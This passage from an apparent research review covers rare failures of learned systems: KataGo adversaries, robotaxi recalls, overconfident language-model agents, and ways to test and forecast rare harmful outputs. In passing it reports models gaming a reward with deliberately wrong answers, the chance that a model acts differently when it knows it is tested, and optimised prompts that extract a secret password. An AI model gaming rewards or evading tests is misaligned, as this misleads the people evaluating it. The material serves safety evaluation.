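The adversary's 97.3% win rate is almost no guide to how often KataGo would lose to an ordinary opponent. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary players stumble into a winning ring attack once in a million games. The adversary would still win about 973 of every 1,000 games, because it steers every game towards the same weakness.

An attack therefore shows that a weakness exists, but not how often it would come up without an attacker. Some weaknesses may never matter unless somebody looks for them. Likewise, a clean record against ordinary opponents does not show how an agent would do against attackers. Once the attack on KataGo was public and people could copy it, KataGo's opponents changed, and its old record became a worse guide to its future results.

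The comparison with the turkey depends on whether someone is trying to make the policy fail. Ice forms on a footbridge regardless of when the delivery robot crosses, but a thief who wanted the parcels might study the robot's policy to find out when it will cross, and could then make a rare failure happen every day.

### Robotaxis

Self-driving cars combine learned parts, such as networks that recognise objects, with rules and planning software written by engineers. Knowing that a car made a mistake does not tell us which part caused it, so road incidents are weak evidence about learned policies in particular.

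In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over makes sense after many collisions but not when a person is under the car, so this failure fits Hendrycks and colleagues' term "competent errors" well.

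A more recent example of a fault that may have persisted after a repair comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In the Machine Record, an online registry of incidents, *NHTSA opened a recall query* covers Waymo robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo reported no collisions and finished installing corrective software on 17 November 2025. Nearly a year later, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the software had worked, after finding that most of the reported incidents had happened since its installation.

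That count does not prove the correction was useless, because the period after it may have included many more trips, and people may have started watching for the problem. But any American engineer is familiar with stopped school buses, and by then these cars were known to handle them poorly.

Waymo's cars also had repeated trouble with closed roads. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Such recalls are usually software updates. In November the company announced two more, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled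 by hand.

Days earlier, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* lists the incidents the department cited. Three cars had driven into restricted construction zones on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo described the recalls as a standard part of its approach to safety and reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

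Engineers know to expect roadworks and traffic police, so these are not black swans for them. Hendrycks and colleagues had used a traffic officer with a stop sign as an example in 2021. The difficulty may be similar to KataGo's, in that a fix for one arrangement of cones or signals does not necessarily work for the next, but the incidents alone are not enough to confirm this.

### How often do policies cope?

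We can't tell from published failures how often trained systems handle unfamiliar situations correctly. Lipton and colleagues built Adventure Seeker to make a DQN fail, and Leike and colleagues deliberately trained on one map. The Go researchers rewarded their adversaries for winning. News reports are also biased toward failures, because reporters rarely cover a robotaxi that stops properly for a school bus.

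Estimating a failure rate requires counting successes as well as failures. If robotaxis had illegally passed 20 of the 1,000 school buses they met, their failure rate would be one in 50. If they had met 100,000, it would be one in 5,000. The second rate could still be unacceptable where children are crossing, but it would suggest a different kind of fault.

In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day. However, the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that replies were delayed, and some cars stood still in the street and blocked traffic.

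## Are language-model agents overconfident in the same way?

Language-model agents are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or using websites. They often overestimate their chance of success, but most of the evidence concerns ordinary tasks that they frequently fail. This differs from the turkey's overconfidence, which came from a record with no failures. Records of the agents' everyday work are enough to show that their stated probabilities are too high. There is much less evidence on whether agents also overlook rare disasters.

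### What coding agents predict

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to software projects. The researchers used automated tests to determine whether each attempt succeeded. Another copy of the same model, which could not run the tests, estimated the probability of success before the attempt, using the task and the existing code, and again afterwards, when it could see the proposed change. In a third version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

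| Model | Estimate before the attempt | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 73% | 61% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 77% | 62% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 61% | 47% | 27% |

These gaps show poor calibration. A useful forecast also needs discrimination, which means giving higher estimates to attempts that succeed than to those that fail. Researchers often measure discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The estimates that the three models made after the attempt scored only 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. A forecaster who gave GPT-5.2-Codex a 35% chance on every task would have been perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish its failures from its successes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes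 the same point about all constant forecasts.

Discrimination was slightly better before the attempt, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64. The differences could be due to chance, since Gemini succeeded only 22 times. But seeing a plausible solution may also make a task look easier than it is. On one task, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success, because it might get the exact name of a browser setting wrong. After seeing the proposed code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

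Looking for bugs improved calibration for all three models. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about 11 points for successes and 12 for failures, so it became less confident overall but no better at telling the two apart. Rescaling its ordinary estimates to fit the known outcomes improved calibration far more, reducing the expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and observed success) from 0.42 to 0.01. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for failures than for successes, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

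Doubts that arose during the work did little to predict failure either. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. It fell further on attempts that succeeded than on those that failed.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds overconfidence and suggests that agents tend to justify an action once they have committed to it. This tendency may contribute, but the agents in the SWE-bench study were already overconfident before they started work.

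### Does failure lower their confidence?

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models learned from failure when it cost them money. Each model received nine offers of programming jobs, one after another. It could decline or accept each offer, and an accepted job gained it $1 if it succeeded or lost it $1 if it failed. The researchers chose tasks that the model had a 50% chance of solving, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. The prompt included the results of earlier jobs.

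Every model still predicted a success rate above 50%. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began accepting only about half of the contracts and earned more, but its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. It became more cautious but not much better at predicting its own success. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, so the losses came mainly from inaccurate estimates.

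### Results on newer models

Overconfidence is still common among agents in 2026, but not universal. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a preliminary study in which agents recreated a program from its compiled version and documentation, then estimated their score on hidden tests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes estimated a score in the mid-90s when its real score was below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points.

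*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a study of question answering, found a similar contrast. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Both companies have since released newer models.

Smaller models tend to be more overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their predictions for the harder benchmark, but not by enough.

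Long tasks are also difficult for agents to judge. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents' average confidence halfway through was 77%, but their success rate was 31%. Their average confidence had fallen only to 65% by the end.

### Why paying for right answers can raise confidence

Many language models go through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and pays 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that this training produces overconfidence. If π(y) is the probability that the model gives response y, its expected reward is

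J = Σ π(y), summed over the correct responses.

Suppose a model gives the correct response to a problem 60% of the time. Training raises J by shifting the other 40% of the probability to that response, and the reward includes no incentive to stay uncertain. Ma and colleagues point out that J is highest when one correct response has all the probability, and that this certainty can carry over to similar problems where the favoured response is wrong.

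The argument shows only that the reward permits certainty. If a problem has several correct responses, any mixture of them also earns the maximum reward. Like the delivery robot's 99% for crossing the bridge, π(y) is the probability of taking an action, not an estimate of whether the action will succeed.

The experiments support the argument only in part. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to its own output, rose from about 88% to 98%. A measure of overconfidence based on those probabilities rose from 0.312 to 0.362 across five sets of problems. But when the researchers asked the model to state its confidence, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363, probably partly because accuracy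 increased. The stated confidence also became worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, with discrimination falling from 0.61 to 0.53.

### Paying for calibrated confidence

One remedy is to include the stated confidence in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a method called RLCR, which pays

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts. If the model has a chance p of being right, its best policy is to state q = p, which earns p² on average. The model therefore gains from being more accurate as well as from being honest.

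A logarithmic penalty also favours honest forecasts, but it can make a deliberately wrong answer the better choice. A model with a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0. The wrong answer is the better choice whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%. In a toy task, a model trained with this penalty gave deliberately wrong answers almost every time and achieved perfect calibration with 0% accuracy. A model trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time and was still well calibrated.

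Ma and colleagues found that RLCR improved calibration but reduced accuracy somewhat. They explain the trade-off with a result about gradients, the directions in which training adjusts a network. If a model is overconfident, and its confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, the adjustment that most increases accuracy also increases confidence. It therefore conflicts with any adjustment that improves calibration.

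Their method, DCPO, separates the two signals. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then its confidence. The reward for correctness adjusts only the probabilities of the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward adjusts only those of the confidence. The confidence target combines whether that attempt was correct with the share of the group's attempts that were correct, which is a steadier signal than a single result.

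| Training, with stated confidence | Average accuracy on mathematics | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

GRPO reached 60.4% when the model did not have to state its confidence, so DCPO improved calibration at no apparent cost in accuracy.

However, DCPO penalises the absolute difference between the confidence and its target, which could lead a model to understate small risks. Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time, and the target gives equal weight to the attempt's own result and the group's success rate. The target is then 0.95 for a correct attempt and 0.45 for a wrong one. If the model can't distinguish correct attempts from wrong ones, it minimises its average penalty by always stating 95%, which implies a 5% risk of failure when the true risk is 10%.

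These methods concern single answers. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent for predicting, at every step of a simulated household task, whether the whole attempt would succeed. The agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. It learned to recognise from the start which tasks it was likely to fail, but was worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task.

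### Paying for "I don't know"

Another approach gives the model a fixed reward for saying that it is uncertain, set between the rewards for a wrong and a right answer. *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can produce either too much or too little abstention. If the reward for uncertainty is 0.8, GRPO discourages abstaining once more than 80% of the model's definite answers to a problem are right. On hard problems, the model can get the reward every time without learning to solve them. Llama-3.1-8B initially got 19% of the mathematics problems right, and when the reward for uncertainty was 0.5 or more, it ended up abstaining on nearly every problem during training.

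Zeng and colleagues treat both outcomes as faults, but they follow directly from the payment. A model that earns 0.8 for abstaining should answer only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right. Their method, UCPO, instead adjusts the incentive for each problem. It multiplies the advantage of a right answer by

γ = (1 − u) × w/(u + w) − u × r/(r + w),

where r, w and u are the shares of right, wrong and uncertain attempts in the group. With three right, three wrong and two uncertain attempts, γ is about 0.33, so training encourages abstention. With one right, one wrong and six uncertain, it is about −0.34, so training discourages it.

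On two sets of general multiple-choice questions, UCPO raised Llama's accuracy on the questions it answered from 44% to 59%, compared with 49% for GRPO. The UCPO-trained model abstained on 47% of the questions. Counting every question, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 51% under GRPO to 17%, while right answers fell from 49% to about 36%. Some of the lost right answers were probably lucky guesses. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful a mistake would be. With a calibrated probability, users could decide how confident the model must be before it answers, whereas UCPO sets this during training.

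### When a familiar action stops working

The text game with the locked chest shows how reinforcement learning can weaken a rarely needed response. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a Bayesian player, which switched from the key to the hammer with a probability equal to its belief that the rule had changed. It then trained them further with GRPO. The figures below are for a rule that changes 5% of the time.

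| Probability of choosing the hammer | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian player | 21% | 57% |
| Model before reinforcement learning | 22% | 56% |
| Model after reinforcement learning | 10% | 77% |
| Policy with the highest reward | 0% | 100% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's choices no longer matched the probability that the rule had changed, but they were better, so the training had not simply made the model less responsive to evidence of a change.

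The result changed when the original games rarely showed a timely switch. The researchers mixed in a player that kept trying the key until it had failed four times. When the switch appeared in one of every 23 decisions made after two failures, the models learned to switch in 9 of 10 training runs with small groups. When it appeared in one of every 232 or less often, they learned to switch in none of 90 runs. Training also cut the small probability that the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half.

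This happens because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If every attempt at a changed chest fails, all the attempts get the same score and the model learns nothing from them, while using the key is still rewarded on ordinary chests. A run had a 50% chance of learning to switch when the expected number of groups with at least one hammer success was about 35. The chance was about 10% when the expected number was ten, and about 90% when it was 80.

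With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the rare switch, which none had learned with the original amount. For a switch ten times rarer, a run would need about 40 times the original amount to have an even chance of learning it.

This is closer to the turkey problem than poor calibration is, because routine success strengthens the routine and weakens the alternative. However, the evidence comes only from a small synthetic game played by models with at most 85 million parameters. In a preliminary test of a real model with 7 billion parameters, training after the initial stage made the model more willing to switch after a failure, but it could not yet play whole games reliably.

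### Ordinary errors and rare disasters

An agent can be well calibrated on average and still badly wrong about rare disasters. Suppose it states 90% confidence on each of 10,000 tasks and succeeds on 90% of the ordinary ones, but on ten tasks it will certainly delete a customer's database. Those ten tasks add only 0.0009 to its calibration error, and a random sample of 100 tasks would miss all of them about 90% of the time. Even if the sample included one, the deletion would count the same as a minor bug if the evaluation recorded only success or failure.

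An average can hide large errors. In the program-rebuilding study, Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores. But when it and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to recreate the programming language PHP, both estimated their scores at about 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%. Both recognised that the work had gone badly but underestimated how badly. This is a single case, and nothing suggests that the error was dangerous.

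*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes a theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala that also gives a reason not to rely on average calibration. According to the theorem, even a language model calibrated on its training text must sometimes invent facts of the kind that appear only once in that text. But the theorem is about rare facts, many of them harmless, rather than rare disasters.

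Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, offer a closer link. They used GRPO to train a minimal model to forecast random events, rewarding it based on the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome. GRPO normally divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. With this step, the model forecast the lowest allowed probability, 1%, for every type of event with a true probability below 50%. Without it, the forecasts were well calibrated. A larger model showed the same pattern when forecasting the results of biological experiments.

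If an event has a true probability of 10% and a group is split evenly between forecasts of 10% and 1%, the 10% forecast scores 2.3 points more when the event happens, and the 1% forecast scores about 0.1 more when it doesn't. The 10% forecast is better on average because its rare gains outweigh its frequent small losses. But dividing by the spread of the scores makes both differences the same size. This discards how much the forecaster loses when a rare event occurs, which is why such events matter. Training therefore reinforces the 1% forecast, which scores higher more often.

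The experiment did not include forecasts below 1%, so it can't show how a model would treat a risk of one in 10,000. The fault isn't common to all reinforcement learning, since it didn't occur with PPO. It also doesn't explain the puzzle result, because the puzzle researchers had already left out the division.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) tested three small models that repeatedly used a tool, varying its failure rate from one in five to one in 10,000. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their stated confidence rose unevenly as failures became rarer, from about 53% at the highest failure rate to between the 70s and 90s at the lowest. This resembles the turkey's growing confidence, but the models stated their confidence while explaining a failure that had already happened, so it is weak evidence of whether they had expected one.

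A more direct test would be to give agents clean records of different lengths, keep the hidden danger the same, and ask them how likely a disaster is on the next task. If their confidence rose with the length of the record, researchers would also need to check whether the agents took fewer precautions. Developers can also estimate the probability of rare failures without asking the model for its confidence, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does for harmful outputs.

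## Can testing find rare failures before deployment?

Testing can find rare failures before deployment if testers can steer it towards dangerous situations or measure how close the system comes to failing. Testing on randomly chosen situations usually takes too long. All these methods work poorly when the tests leave out the kind of situation that causes a disaster.

### The price of random testing

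Showing that a failure rate is below ε takes at least about 1/ε trials. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires 3/ε trials without a failure. If the true rate is exactly ε, the chance of seeing no failures is about 37% after 1/ε trials and 14% after 2/ε.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a self-driving car company to illustrate how much testing may be needed. The company decides that one crash caused by its car outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, so it should deploy the car only if the car causes less than one crash per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident of that, it would need to drive about 300 million miles without causing a crash.

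The usual guarantees for sample averages require even more trials, because they depend on the range of possible returns. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, requires a number of trials proportional to the square of that range. If the penalty for a crash is 100 million times the reward for an ordinary one-mile trip, the bound requires about 10¹⁶ times as many trips as it would without crashes.

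Waymo's driverless fleet has now covered this kind of distance, with 271.3 million miles reported without a human driver up to June 2026. Even a perfect record over that distance would leave an upper bound of about 1.1 crashes per 100 million miles, slightly above the limit set by the company in the example. The fleet's recorded rate of crashes causing serious injury or death is about 0.01 per million miles, which implies roughly three such crashes. With three events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 3 per 100 million miles, so the data can't show whether the true rate is above or below the limit. These figures also count crashes regardless of fault, while the limit in the example applies only to crashes that the car causes.

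The same data are enough to answer an easier question, whether Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo estimates that human drivers on comparable roads have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, about 20 times the rate of its own cars, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that also found a lower rate for the robotaxis, at 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. But Waymo had to put its cars on the road to collect this evidence, and it changed their software along the way.

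### Learning from an agent's weaker versions

Testers could save most of this effort if they knew which situations were dangerous. Write x for the starting conditions that testers can choose, such as the shape of a road, and f(x) for the agent's chance of failing from x. The obvious way to learn f is to collect many failures and train a network to recognise what led to them. A good agent fails too rarely for this to work, but the same agent failed much more often earlier in its training. Uesato and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, therefore built their failure predictor as follows:

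1. During training, record where each episode started and whether the agent failed. Also record how far training had progressed and how much randomness the agent was adding to its actions in order to explore.
2. Leave out the earliest episodes, when the agent failed almost constantly.
3. Train a second network to predict failure from the rest of these records.
4. Use its predictions for the finished agent as an estimate of f(x). Call this estimate f̂(x).

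To search for a failure, the testers draw thousands of starting conditions at random and compute f̂ for each, which takes little compute. They run the agent only from the one with the highest f̂, and repeat with fresh draws until the agent fails. Drawing fresh starts protects the search against errors in f̂, though if f̂ were perfect, it would be faster to keep running the agent from the single most dangerous start.

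Uesato and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a racing car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, an agent had to keep a humanoid body standing from various starting poses. They trained five agents for each task, and the search figures below are medians.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
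| Episodes to find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes needed | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

At one failure in 110,000 episodes, random testers would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. The humanoid agent had trained for just under 300,000 episodes, so a random test as long as its training could still find none. The random search took an average of 77 hours of computing time, while the guided search took six minutes, after 70 minutes of training the predictor.

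A simpler search replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. For the humanoid, it was usually faster than random testing, taking a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. But one of the five agents passed every replayed case and could still fall from other poses. Similarly, KataGo learned to stop one version of the ring attack and then lost to another.

Random testing was also a poor way to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 had never fallen, so the testers could not rank those 36. They used the predictor to select a version that fell less than a third as often as the one they would have chosen by random testing. The latest version was not reliably the safest, probably because falls were too rare for training to have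 much effect on their frequency.

### Estimating the failure rate without bias

Finding a failure doesn't show how often failures happen. If testers run only the most dangerous cases, the share that fail will be far higher than in deployment. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving less weight to results from situations that are more common in testing than in deployment.

Let P(x) be the probability of starting condition x in normal use and Q(x) its probability in the tests. Each test has an outcome c, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate from n tests is

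p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(x) c, where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x).

The average value of this estimate is

Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x) = Σ P(x) f(x),

which is the true failure rate. Q cancels out, so a bad choice of tests makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. However, the testers must give some chance of selection to every situation in which the agent can fail.

Suppose the delivery robot has better tyres and now falls on only one icy crossing in ten, while ice is still present on one day in 200. Its true failure rate is 0.05%. A thousand random tests would have a 61% chance of including no falls at all. If the testers make half of their thousand tests icy, they should see about 50 falls. Each icy test has a weight of 0.005/0.5 = 0.01, so the estimate is

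50 × 0.01/1,000 = 0.05%.

Its standard error is about 14% of the true rate. Random testing would need about 105,000 crossings to be that precise.

Uesato and colleagues proved that the most precise estimate of the failure rate comes from choosing each start with a probability proportional to its usual probability, P(x), times the square root of its failure rate, f(x). In practice, they draw a start at random and keep it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure rate, f̂(x). A start with a predicted failure rate of 1% has a 10% chance of being kept, and one with a rate of 0.01% has a 1% chance. With this method, they estimated the failure rate to within a factor of three, at 95% confidence. Random testing needed 14 times as many driving episodes and 34 times as many humanoid episodes to do the same.

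The reduction in testing is much smaller for estimating the failure rate than for finding one failure, because a search can stop at the first weakness while an estimate has to cover all of them.

### When strong agents fail differently

The method assumes that an agent's weaker versions fail in ways related to how the finished agent fails. The predictor must identify which situations are hard, but its estimate of the overall failure rate can be wrong. If its estimates are all ten times too high but rank the starts correctly, the search will choose the same tests as it would with accurate estimates. A danger that only the finished agent faces might never appear in the records.

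If the robot also falls whenever low sun blinds its cameras, which happens on one ice-free trip in 1,000, its true failure rate is about 0.15%. The testers don't know about glare and still make half of their tests icy. In 61% of such test runs, none of the 500 ice-free crossings has glare, and the estimate stays near 0.05%, a third of the true rate. If one crossing does have glare, that fall has a weight of 1.99 and raises the estimate to about 0.25%. The average over many test runs is still correct, but most runs underestimate the danger. The two-action example had the same problem, since its averages were unbiased but misled nine agents in ten.

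Uesato and colleagues reduced this risk for the humanoid by making the predictor output higher failure rates for poses unlike any in its records. They also suggested running random tests alongside the guided ones and trusting the random tests if they find several failures, which at most doubles the testing required. Their estimates matched reference rates from 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones, so the predictor apparently missed few failures in these two tasks. Nobody can check the estimates this way for an agent whose failures are too rare to find through random testing.

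### Extending a line beyond the tests

Running the agent from dangerous starting points means causing some failures, which may be unacceptable outside a simulator. The alternative is to measure in ordinary tests how close the system comes to failing, then extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this for language models, which may face billions of queries after passing tests on a few thousand.

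A language model can give different responses to the same query, so each query has some probability of producing a harmful one. If that probability is one in a million, a tester who reads one response will almost certainly see a refusal. But testers with access to the model's output probabilities can often calculate the probability of a particular harmful response without waiting for the model to produce it.

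Jones and colleagues convert p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p does. They take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line,

log S = aψ + b,

where S is the share of queries with a higher score. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, log S is close to a straight line in the upper tail. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this pattern for their scores.

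As a simplified example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and the most dangerous has a p of one in 10,000. Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 raises ψ from −2.63 to −2.22. If the tail is straight, each further tenfold increase in rarity raises ψ by about another 0.41.

| Number of queries | Score of the most dangerous | Its chance of a harmful response |
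|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would probably have seen nothing wrong. Risk can also build up when no single query is dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%.

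Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72% of cases, which is worse for safety because underestimates give developers false confidence. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions from developers, again with fairly small errors.

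Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, but a model can give the same information in other words. When the researchers instead sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term, they forecast whether the most dangerous query would produce it more than half the time, and 75% of these forecasts were correct. In all the experiments, the forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the tests. Extending them to billions of queries assumes that the linear trend continues far beyond that range. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, but attackers adapt their queries to the model.

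### Estimating one chance in a billion

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with extrapolation. They used small language models that always chose the most likely next word or word fragment, so p, the probability that a given input produces the target output, was always 0 or 1. Jones and colleagues' score cannot be used in this case.

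The inputs were random sequences, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find outputs with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of these outputs.

The importance sampling methods used the model's gradients to find input words that made the target output more likely, tested inputs with more of those words, and reweighted the results. The extrapolation methods ran the model on ordinary inputs and analyzed its internal activations, the numbers it computes before choosing an output. The better extrapolation method split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. It treated the parts as independent and paired the first part from each run with the second part from every other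 run, which gave about 4 billion artificial samples from 65,536 real ones.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and the split-activation method came second. Fitting a bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every output.

Even so, Wu and Hilton argue that extrapolation is worth developing, because importance sampling works only if testers can find an input that causes the failure. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is computationally infeasible, but testers can easily estimate the probability that a random input produces it. Treating the output as random gives about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

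A model might also recognise when it is being tested and misbehave only in real use. Testers might never produce the cue that triggers the misbehaviour. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophe over a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least some probability to anything the model might encounter. Their experiments fall far short of this, with models of at most four layers, inputs whose words were independent of one another, and outputs of a single word or fragment, which a developer could simply block.

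### A rare kind of input that the tests lack

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed why forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues go wrong. They split the error into three main parts:

- **Chance.** The ten highest scores in a test set depend on which inputs the testers happened to draw. With the usual method of fitting the line, this makes forecasts slightly too high on average, which may be one reason why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only a third of the time.
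- **Curvature.** If the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, the forecast is too low. If they level off, it is too high.
- **A missing kind of input.** If deployment includes a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test set lacks, the line describes only the other kinds, and the forecast can be far too low.

In the worked example, suppose one query in 20,000 uses a trick that produces a harmful response 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing no such query, in which case the testers would still forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 60 chance of producing a harmful response. But about five of those 100,000 queries would use the trick, so the actual worst case would be 90%. Fitting the line better won't help if the ordinary queries carry no information about the trick.

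Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven language models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with the smallest Qwen3 model, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Either a missing kind of prompt or a tail that curves upwards would explain this, and the shortfall alone doesn't distinguish between them.

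### Training a model to fail predictably

Since the shape of the tail depends on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum proposed training the model to make the forecast more accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment. They fit the line to the test set, use it to predict the highest scores in the other set, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error.

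A model could reduce this error by becoming more dangerous, for example by raising its ordinary scores until they line up with its worst ones. In one run without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the model's highest chance of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any adjustment that would directly raise an input's risk score. They also penalise changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

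They tried this in two settings, each with a rare kind of input that the small test set usually lacked. In a password game, a language model had to keep a secret word from users, and 0.32% of the prompts had endings that an algorithm had optimised to extract it. In a gridworld, a reinforcement learning agent had to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the maps were full of traps. The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became on new passwords and maps.

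| Training | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
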